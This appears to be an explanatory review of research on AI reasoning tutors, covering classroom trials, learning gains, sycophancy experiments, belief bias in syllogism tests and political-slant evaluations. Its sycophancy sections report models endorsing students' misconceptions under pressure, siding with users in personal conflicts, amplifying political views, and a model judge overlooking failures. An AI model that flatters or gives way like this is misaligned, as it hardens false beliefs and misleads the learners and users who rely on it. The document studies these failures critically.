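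Twenty people fluent in English then argued with both LFTutor and the basic tutor, for five to ten rounds each. Participants had voted both debate texts logically valid, so the tutors were telling people that reasoning they had accepted was flawed. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated LFTutor 4.15 for helpfulness and the basic tutor 3.35. LFTutor also had significantly higher ratings on all of the eight problems except repetition. Six participants noticed that the basic tutor was easier to persuade.

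Participants preferred LFTutor in their ratings, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether they could spot a fallacy in a new text or measure their stances. The "stance change" measure records whether the tutor gave in, so we can't tell whether learners' views of the candidates or policies changed.

### Maike and the learner's own essay

Maike is a chatbot from ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation in Spain, that discusses an essay the learner has written. It has no fixed verdict on the learner's position. In *Maike*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe four modules, each passing its results to the next, and illustrate them with an invented student writing about whether social media hinders or enhances critical thinking.

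The first module automatically labels the claims, premises and counterarguments in a text, a task called argument mining, and rates the quality of each. It also rates the whole essay for logic, persuasiveness and treatment of other views. The student argues that social media can enhance critical thinking, partly because some users write long posts, "which might show deep thinking". Maike marks this premise as weak.

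The second module chooses a teaching strategy to suit the weakness, such as asking for clarification, evidence, a counterargument or a hidden assumption. The third writes several critical questions and picks one. Here Maike asks how we can know that people who write long posts are thinking critically and not just sharing strong opinions.

The last module discusses the question with the student, who first suggests that writing a lot shows that someone has thought about the subject. When Maike asks what evidence would show the difference, the student proposes that thoughtful writers use facts or explain different sides. She then adds this condition to her essay, which improves one of her reasons without changing her stance.

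Favero and colleagues expect this approach to limit the influence of a model's biases, because Maike asks questions instead of asserting content. This is too optimistic, since the choice of question can favour a side, as it could with the bus essay. In the example, the student also writes that most content on social media encourages quick reactions, and Maike could have asked for evidence of that instead. Maike also ends by telling the student what critical thinking usually involves, which is a mild assertion.

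Maike's restraint is a drawback on settled questions. The version that Favero and colleagues later used in classrooms does not check facts, and its instructions forbid substantive answers. If a pupil wrote that the MMR vaccine causes autism, this version could ask about her evidence but not correct her.

### Maike in four Swiss schools

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports Maike's first classroom trial, in June and July 2026. The 65 students, aged 17 on average, were taking the International Baccalaureate's Theory of Knowledge course. They wrote in English, a second language for most of them, on the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" Each student drafted an essay alone for about half an hour, then spent about an hour revising it with a chatbot.

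The researchers randomly assigned students to Maike or to a simpler chatbot. Both ran on Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and had the same interface, with a "Think" mode for discussing ideas and a "Write" mode for planning revisions. Both were instructed not to write any of the essay. Only Maike analysed the essay, generated eight questions and chose among them, and tracked what the student seemed to understand. The trial tested whether adding these features to the simpler chatbot makes a difference. It had no group that revised without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either one helped.

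Two teachers graded the essays without knowing which chatbot a student had used or which draft came first. After excluding three students who had barely done the task, Favero and colleagues found that 12 of 30 Maike users (40%) improved their overall score, compared with 13 of 32 students who used the simpler chatbot (41%). Three students' scores fell with the simpler chatbot and none fell with Maike, but these numbers are too small to show that Maike prevents bad revisions. A larger share of students improved their logic score with the simpler chatbot (34%) than with Maike (17%).

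About 56% of students' messages to Maike concerned the argument itself, compared with 44% for the simpler chatbot, whose users asked more about wording and other surface matters. The evidence for this difference was weaker after Favero and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.087). Maike users who more often discussed an idea and later made a substantial edit tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.14 in the other group. However, this was one of thirteen patterns examined, and stronger students may simply discuss ideas and make substantial edits more often.

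The grading also shows how much harder research is without an answer key. The teachers were meant to score five qualities, but Favero and colleagues dropped two, the use of evidence and how fairly an essay dealt with opposing views, because the teachers agreed on them no more often than by chance. Dealing fairly with opposing views is one of the main things a reasoning tutor should teach.

The trial's reported results include no measure of whether students changed their stances. A student could have switched from arguing that AI changes what it means to learn to arguing that it doesn't, without any change in her score. A later trial could easily check for this, because Maike already labels the main position in each draft a student submits.

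### Learning gains in ordinary subjects

Most research on language-model tutors does not measure learning. Adak and colleagues examined about 88 studies and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, for example by rating the tutor's replies. Only 10 measured learning in people, and only one of those tested whether learners could apply what they had learned to new material or still remembered it later. Many of the others had different aims, such as building better simulated students, so these figures are not failure rates. A Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools found strong causal evidence in only 20, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

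Adak and colleagues report that students in several controlled studies learned more with a language-model tutor, but the benefit depended on how the tutor taught, whether students engaged with it, what the researchers compared it with, and when they tested the students. One tutor, Ruffle&Riley, held students' interest better than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning.

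One of the better results comes from a study, described in Stanford's *Research Notes*, in which human tutors reviewed replies from LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, before students saw them. The tutors approved 76% of the replies with little or no editing. Students who had worked with LearnLM succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone and 56% for those who received fixed hints.

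*One Click Away* reports more modest results from a longer trial, which ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students practised mathematics on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as researchers would expect from Khan Academy practice without the AI. The headline of Barshay (2026), *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, suggests that a tutor that only asks questions has to persuade students to answer them. This may be harder for a tutor like Maike, whose questions don't lead to a right answer that the student can hand in.

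AI help can also change the pace of work. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a randomized experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County. Students with AI support attempted fewer mathematics questions but answered them more accurately.

Two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland appear to have opposite results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the first, in which 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the students were not randomly assigned to use it more, so the keener ones might have done better anyway.

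The second study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, was a randomized trial. Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave 15 of 30 instructors a study assistant for their courses, which had 2,379 undergraduates in total. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials. Grades in courses with the assistant were 0.29 standard deviations lower across the full sample, and 0.37 lower when the researchers compared only sections of the same course. Recorded participation in online coursework also fell sharply. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

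These losses are hard to attribute to tutoring. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If they alone had caused the drop of 0.29 standard deviations, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations on average (0.29 ÷ 0.15), which is implausible. The instructors or the other students may have behaved differently, or the groups may have differed by chance. The assistant also answered questions directly by default, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer, so the trial is poor evidence against tutors that withhold answers.

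Its records of how students used the assistant are more relevant to reasoning tutors. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. When free to choose, these students rarely used the assistant the way Maike is meant to be used.

The main outcomes in all these studies were grades, test scores, accuracy or activity, rather than learners' opinions. Those measures are reasonable for mathematics, where a change of mind usually shows up as a right or wrong answer. But the Maryland trial also included humanities and social science courses, where students could have moved towards the assistant's view of a contested question without any effect on their grades.

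### Better critical reading after two weeks

A small experiment with university students found the strongest gain in reasoning itself. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 46 students with little or no training in critical reading each read six short research papers over two weeks and answered critical questions about them. Some discussed their answers with one language-model agent, which took the perspective of a researcher from another field. Others did so with several agents from different fields. The rest received only a written reminder to revise their answers.

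Before and after the two weeks, all the students answered set questions about a paper they had not seen before. Four doctoral students graded the answers without knowing which test they came from. Scores rose by 1.28 standard deviations in the group with several agents and by 1.18 in the group with one, but the group without agents did not improve significantly. These gains are measured against each group's own earlier scores, so they are not directly comparable with VanLehn's or Abrami's figures. Each group also had only 15 or 16 students. Still, the students had to apply their skills to a new paper, which is a harder test than revising an essay with the tutor's help.

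Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the agents changed what students thought of the papers' conclusions. The "Student's Position" part of their grading scale measures how well a student develops a position, so a student could have earned full marks whether she came to share the agents' opinions or reject them.

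## Do AI tutors give way to what the learner already thinks?

A tutor can influence a learner without disagreeing with her. Suppose the pupil with the bus essay starts at 7 out of 10 in her support for free buses, and a tutor praises her case and finds more evidence for it until she reaches 8. If she had started at 3, the same tutor would have helped her down to 2. The arguments about free buses are the same in both cases, so the tutor's habit of agreeing explains why she would move in opposite directions. Sycophancy therefore counts as steering, even though the learner's own opinion sets the direction.

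Shapira and colleagues showed that training on human preferences can encourage AI to agree with users. Experiments have also shown that people rate agreeable replies more highly, and that these replies change what they think.

### Why agreement makes people surer

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that agreement can strengthen a belief even in someone who reasons perfectly. By their account, this can happen without vanity or wishful thinking if the learner assumes that the tutor's examples are a fair sample, when the tutor actually picks them to fit what she has said.

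Suppose either free buses usually cut traffic, and traffic fell in 80% of the cities that tried them, or they usually don't, and it fell in 20%. A pupil thinks the first is 60% likely and tells the tutor that free buses cut traffic. The tutor then chooses cities as if she were right, so traffic fell in 80% of its examples, whatever the real figure. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, one example of a city where traffic fell should raise her belief from 60% to 86%, and a second to 96%.

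Batista and Griffiths prove that a tutor like this leaves learners, on average, no closer to the truth. They assume that learners state each hypothesis h with probability p(h), which is how likely the evidence so far makes it. The chance that the tutor then shows a particular example d is p(d), the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the hypotheses. Bayes' rule divides by this same sum, so the two cancel when we average a learner's revised belief over every example she might see:

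Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h).

In the bus example, the average belief stays at 60% no matter how many cities the tutor describes. But 60% of learners end up almost certain that free buses cut traffic, and the other 40% end up almost certain that they don't. The hypothetical sycophantic tutor described earlier had the same effect on its four learners.

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 adults, who played a guessing game with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and between rounds the chatbot showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might next see 8, 10, 12 from a chatbot told to confirm guesses, or 2, 8, 14 from one told to contradict them. Another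 group saw random sequences of even numbers, whatever they guessed.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A model given no instructions about which examples to choose had much the same effect as one told to confirm participants' guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and hardly any found the rule. The game was abstract and took about five minutes, so we can't infer from it how strongly people would react on a subject they care about.

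### Hints in a quiz

Researchers can measure how far a model gives way by asking it a question with a known answer and changing only what the student says about it. Arvin (2025) did this in *Check My Work?* with five OpenAI models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 subjects. The simulated student offered no opinion, asked whether one option was right, or said she was torn between two. Her suggestions were sometimes correct and sometimes wrong.

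GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, answered 68% of the questions correctly when the student offered no opinion. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones, a gap of about 30 points. For GPT-4o, the gap was about 8 points. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano assigned a 64% probability to the correct answer, B. When the student suggested C instead, it assigned a 99% probability to C.

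When the models changed their answers, they mostly switched to an option the student had mentioned. GPT-4.1 did this on 6.2% of questions and switched to some other option on 1.7%. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 18.8% and 2.8%. Larger models were generally swayed less, but GPT-4.1 was swayed more than GPT-4o, an older and generally less capable model.

Arvin worries that this could widen gaps between students, because those who already lean towards the right answer are the most likely to get it from the tutor. But the models had to reply with a single letter. A tutor would normally explain its answer and might catch a mistake while doing so.

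### Students who push back

Students also argue with corrections. To test how tutors respond, Kasneci and Kasneci built EduFrameTrap, a set of simulated tutoring dialogues about 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each dialogue, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then presses the tutor to agree. Only the tutor's second reply counts towards the result.

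The student applies one of three kinds of pressure. She may defend the error with jargon that is valid elsewhere but out of place in an introductory course, such as the language of relativity in a lesson on ordinary motion. She may instead appeal to authority by saying that her notes support her, or try to save face by asking the tutor not to tell her she is wrong. She also states the misconception with low, medium or high confidence. Combining the 360 misconceptions with three pressures and three levels of confidence gives 3,240 dialogues. Kasneci and Kasneci used 972 to refine their scoring and the other 2,268 to test GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the percentage of second replies that endorsed or blurred the misconception.

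| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-place jargon | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Appeal to authority | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| Face-saving | 18.1 | 8.9 |
| All dialogues | 14.2 | 14.0 |

The two models each failed in about one reply in seven overall, but they had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 usually recognized misplaced jargon but gave way more often when a student wanted reassurance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern.

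The student's confidence made little difference, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to jargon in 27% of dialogues with a tentative student, compared with 12% and 14% at the two higher levels of confidence. A tutor may be no safer with hesitant students than with insistent ones.

Failures also clustered by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to jargon in 30% of the chemistry dialogues, and GPT-5.2 gave way to face-saving in 29% of the economics dialogues. The economics result is the most relevant to reasoning tutors, because essays on policies such as free buses often depend on economic claims.

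### Who decides whether a tutor gave in?

A tutor that politely gives in to a learner can look like one that politely corrects them, so the scoring matters as much as the dialogues. The two tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also served as the judges, and each judged both tutors' replies. They disagreed on 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 9.3% of Claude's. GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies, but it also missed most of Claude's failures, so the reason was probably mainly a lenient standard rather than favouritism.

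Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and ruled that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned 10. If the same share of all the passed replies were failures, the overall failure rate would be about 23% rather than 14%. But the researchers made these rulings themselves, and someone more tolerant of hedging would have counted fewer failures.

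### Is giving way a safety problem?

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that such failures are a matter of safety. They discuss three opposing views, one of which is that polite agreement is only a flaw in quality, which better prompts could fix and existing tests of factual accuracy already cover. They reply that students trust tutors and seldom check what they are told, so a reply that is harmless in the usual sense can still leave a lasting false belief. Accuracy tests can also miss the problem, since a model may correct an error and abandon the correction a moment later. This is a good argument for a separate test but a weaker one for the word "safety", because no students took part and, as they acknowledge, the results don't show that anyone would learn less.

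Others think tutors should often defer to a teacher's authority. Kasneci and Kasneci agree on matters of convention. If a pupil's notes use an unusual symbol for velocity, the tutor should use it too. But if the pupil has written that heavy objects always fall faster in a vacuum, the tutor should say that the notes are wrong.

The remaining objection is that blunt correction can discourage learners, so softening it may be good teaching. One reply is that a tutor can be gentle as long as it still corrects the mistake. For example, it can tell an anxious pupil that her mistake is a common one while making clear that her answer is wrong.

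### Repeating the learner's argument back to her

Giving way is harder to spot when the dispute is about reasoning rather than a fact. Before building LFTutor, Shi and colleagues ran a pilot study with simulated dialogues in which GPT-4o tutored a student who believed a fallacious text. In 53% of the dialogues, the tutor never explicitly challenged the student. In 60%, it repeated the student's responses without adding anything useful, such as a further question.

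The tutor also relied on a single strategy in 90% of the dialogues, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. This advice applies to almost any argument, so a student can agree with it without finding the flaw in her own.

This pilot was designed so that the student was wrong, which made agreeing with the student an error. On a contested question, such as whether cities should make their buses free, researchers can't mark a tutor's agreement as an error, because it may be a fair judgement of a good essay. To detect sycophancy on such questions, they need to compare the replies with something other than an answer key.

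### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the judgements of 11 models with people's. Given thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had ruled against the poster. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these. According to *The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, they usually did so in objective-sounding language rather than bluntly, and might describe deceptive behaviour as "unconventional".

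Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking with a sycophantic or a critical model about a conflict from their own lives.

People who received affirming replies were surer that they had been in the right. On a seven-point scale, they scored about 2.0 and 1.5 points higher than the other group in the imagined conflicts and 1.0 point higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.0 to 1.5 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.5 in the real ones. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those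 who had received affirmation. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

These effects on judgement depended on whether the reply endorsed the person's behaviour, and a warm, humanlike style did not change them. This supports Kasneci and Kasneci's distinction between tact and surrender. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't weaken its influence either, although they trusted it less than when they were told a human wrote it. A notice reminding pupils that their tutor is a machine may therefore do little to protect them.

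Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and training can amplify this kind of preference. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return for more advice.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from agreement raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A pupil might also take a tutor's silence about her conclusion as agreement.

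### Political opinions

Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on questions that deeply divide the public in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used the ordinary chatbot, some used one instructed to validate their views, and some used one instructed to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

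Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the chatbots that questioned people's views had the opposite effect. Participants also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic chatbots. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the ones that questioned their views as highly biased, so asking learners would be a poor way to find out whether a tutor is fair.

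The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated two things sycophantic chatbots do. Some versions gave facts that supported the participant's view, and others gave validation without facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the conversations enjoyable.

This result fits Batista and Griffiths's explanation that the examples a learner sees make her surer. It also suggests that removing flattery from a tutor would not be enough. Suppose a tutor never praised the pupil's bus essay but answered every request for help with another city where free buses had worked. It could harden her stance more than a tutor that called the essay brilliant. Some learners will ask for only supporting examples, since finding them is an ordinary part of writing an essay. The tutor can help find them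 and also mention what happened in the other cities.

All of these participants were adults, and most had a single short conversation, whereas a pupil might use the same tutor for a whole school year. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues on five studies with 3,075 participants, includes one of the few longer experiments, which lasted three weeks. The paper reports that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. The researchers did not study tutoring, but the effect described in the title would be a problem in classrooms if it carried over, because pupils also need to practise arguing with people who don't give way so easily.

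### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy since at least 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o. The update had generally done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI also wrote that a chatbot's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Memory is useful in a tutor, but it also gives the tutor more of the pupil's opinions to agree with.

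Anthropic later used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Few questions in either area have an agreed answer, and models may give way more easily on such questions. If so, results from physics or chemistry would understate the problem for tutors that teach reasoning.

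In its June 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than the one in EduFrameTrap, was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The assessment covered a general assistant, but a discouraging tutor could do harm too.

### A tutor that always objects

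A tutor that always objected would steer learners too, so it would not fix the problem with one that always agrees. If it moved every learner one point towards the opposite side, it would moderate their stances much as the imaginary homogenizing tutor did, including the stances of learners whose arguments were sound.

EduFrameTrap would not detect a tutor that rejects whatever the student says. The student is wrong in every dialogue, so that tutor would get a perfect score. Arvin's design is better in this respect because the student is sometimes right. A tutor that habitually objected would do worse when she mentioned the correct option, whereas one with good judgement would give the same answer whichever option she mentioned.

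The number game offers some evidence that constant contradiction is a poor way to teach. Only 14.1% of participants found the rule when the chatbot chose examples to contradict their guesses, about half as many as with random examples. This is probably because the contradicting chatbot, like the confirming one, based each example on the participant's guess. The sequence 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by two", but it still rises in equal steps, so a participant could move to another rule that was also too narrow. A random sequence could rule out several wrong guesses at once.

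A tutor that constantly objects could also drive learners away. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and a pupil who tires of a tutor's objections can easily switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

For the bus essay, a better rule is for the tutor to base its criticism on the argument, regardless of whether the pupil believes it. If she has ignored the cost, the tutor should say so, even if she asks for reassurance. If she has costed the scheme and answered the main objections, the tutor should tell her that this part of the essay works, rather than invent a weakness to show its independence.

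## Does the model judge an argument by its conclusion?

A tutor that ignores what the pupil wants to hear can still favour one side. Suppose two pupils hand in essays on free buses, one for and one against, with the same strengths and gaps. The tutor asks the supporter for one more source and the opponent for three. Both requests are process feedback, but the opponent may conclude that her side has the weaker case. Process feedback is neutral only if the tutor treats equally good arguments the same way, whatever their conclusions.

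### Robins, whales and belief bias

People tend to find an argument more convincing if they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and often study it with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises lead to a conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives two examples with the same form. In one, all birds have feathers and robins are birds, so robins have feathers. In the other, all mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk.

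Both arguments are valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The second has a false conclusion only because one of its premises is false. A person with belief bias accepts the first and calls the second illogical. The bias can also keep people from noticing bad reasoning when they believe the conclusion. "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that mice are insects, because both need oxygen.

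Researchers have reported similar effects in language models since 2022, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten small and medium-sized models whether syllogisms were valid. The table gives the percentage of syllogisms that two of the models judged correctly, first when they answered immediately and then when they reasoned step by step.

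| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning step by step, its accuracy on valid syllogisms was 39 percentage points lower if the conclusion was false than if it was true. On invalid syllogisms, its accuracy was 31 points lower if the conclusion was true. The average of these two gaps, which researchers call the content effect, was 35 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to about 10 points, and reduced Qwen3-14B's content effect from 21 points to under 2.

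Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the average activations when a model answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid" to get a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, while validity had little similarity to two control concepts. Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could flip its verdict on whether an argument was valid. The models therefore seem to partly confuse whether a conclusion follows from the premises with whether it is true.

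Some larger models have almost no belief bias on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 100% of the time when logic and believability matched and 99.2% when they conflicted. The average gap between those two accuracies across all the models was 10.8 points, and the largest was 46.9, for Llama 3.2 3B.

However, the figures for the weaker models are probably misleading. Many of the syllogisms used made-up words, and the researchers grouped these with the unbelievable ones. As a result, 78% of the items classed as ones where logic and believability agreed were invalid, compared with 26% of the others. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would have shown a 52-point gap between the two groups. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms.

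Organizers of a 2026 contest on this problem, which *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, calculated each system's score as

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

so a system kept its full accuracy only if believability had no effect on it. The FregeLogic entry added formal verification, in which a program checks the argument's logical structure.

That would not help much with the bus essay. "Free buses cut traffic in another city, so they would cut it here" isn't deductively valid. A tutor has to judge how strong the argument is, which leaves more room for the conclusion to influence the verdict. Sometimes that influence is justified. If an argument concludes that whales walk, its conclusion is known to be false, which is a good reason to recheck the premises. But it isn't an established fact that free buses are a bad idea, so a tutor has no similar reason to check one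 side's premises harder.

### The same essay with the opposite conclusion

To test a tutor for this bias directly, researchers could take an essay, write an equally good version that argues the opposite, and compare the scores, praise and number of objections the tutor gives each. No published study appears to have done this with a tutoring system. The closest experiments changed something other than the essay's conclusion, or asked models to rate arguments rather than teach.

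One of them, a Stanford study of AI writing feedback called *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), did use pupils' writing. According to FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds*, the researchers gave four models 600 argumentative essays by middle-school pupils, some about compulsory community service and others about whether aliens made a hill on Mars. They then submitted each essay 12 more times with different descriptions of the pupil. The feedback differed by the pupil's described race and gender, even though the essays had not changed. Leaving out the description may not remove the problem, because *Marked Pedagogies* cites earlier evidence that models can infer a student's identity from an essay alone.

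This shows that feedback can depend on something other than the argument, but not that it depends on the conclusion. Testing for that is harder, because reversing an essay's conclusion means changing its text. The Mars question would also be a poor test, because the evidence is against aliens and a tutor could fairly ask more of a pupil who argued for them.

The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports a larger experiment, published in November 2025. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccination mandates, and then evaluate the statements, which produced 192,000 assessments. When no author was named, the models' assessments agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. When the researchers attributed the same text to a person from China, the models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, agreed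 with the text much less.

The headline finding overstates how well the models did. Four models with similar training can agree because they share a slant, as four examiners from one political party might. Germani and Spitale also measured whether models agreed with a text, but a fair tutor must be able to disagree with an essay and still give it a good mark.

Some models are poor at judging how good an argument is. In *Belief Engine* (2026), a language model correctly identified which side an argument supported in 97% of 97 cases, but its ratings of the arguments' strength had almost no correlation with people's ratings of their quality (r = 0.09). *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) likewise found that most models' ratings didn't track how strong the arguments were meant to be. A tutor with this weakness would usually recognise which side a pupil was on but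 would be poor at judging how well she had argued for it.

One result is some evidence against simple belief bias. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), four models argued both for and against positions they had favoured beforehand, and another model compared the arguments. The judge rated arguments against the writer's own position as clearer, more relevant and better supported. But the study didn't hold argument quality fixed, so the models may simply have written better arguments for the side they didn't favour.

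### Which answers look slanted to readers?

If a tutor does favour some conclusions, its political leanings are a likely source. In the largest study of how people perceive these leanings, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers' slant head to head. They collected 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

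*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

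These measurements are of what readers perceive, and readers can perceive a slant in an answer that contains no false statements. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition because execution gives people no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning.

Many readers might think an answer was balanced if it described experts as divided over whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, but that answer would be wrong. Some of those readers might think a correct answer was partisan. Hall acknowledges that an answer users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that they may not think a factually correct answer is neutral. Readers' perceptions are therefore better evidence about how a tutor handles the death penalty than about how it handles vaccine safety.

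Instructing the models to be neutral made readers perceive less slant and rate the answers more highly. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". A tutor could use these words and still object more often to one side's arguments, so a neutral tone isn't enough. Hall also warns that neutrality can reinforce the status quo.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for slant

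The two companies use language models as graders instead of members of the public. OpenAI's test, which it describes in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), has about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) by looking for five faults:

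- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The three most common faults were that the model amplified the user's view, gave uneven coverage, and presented opinions as its own. The first resembles sycophancy, and the second is closer to the bias in the two bus essays.

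On OpenAI's political bias test, the older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers were nearly objective when the question was neutral or mildly slanted. Emotional questions produced more bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias, but most of the answers it checked were not about politics. A tutor that discusses contested questions all day would have far more opportunities to show bias.

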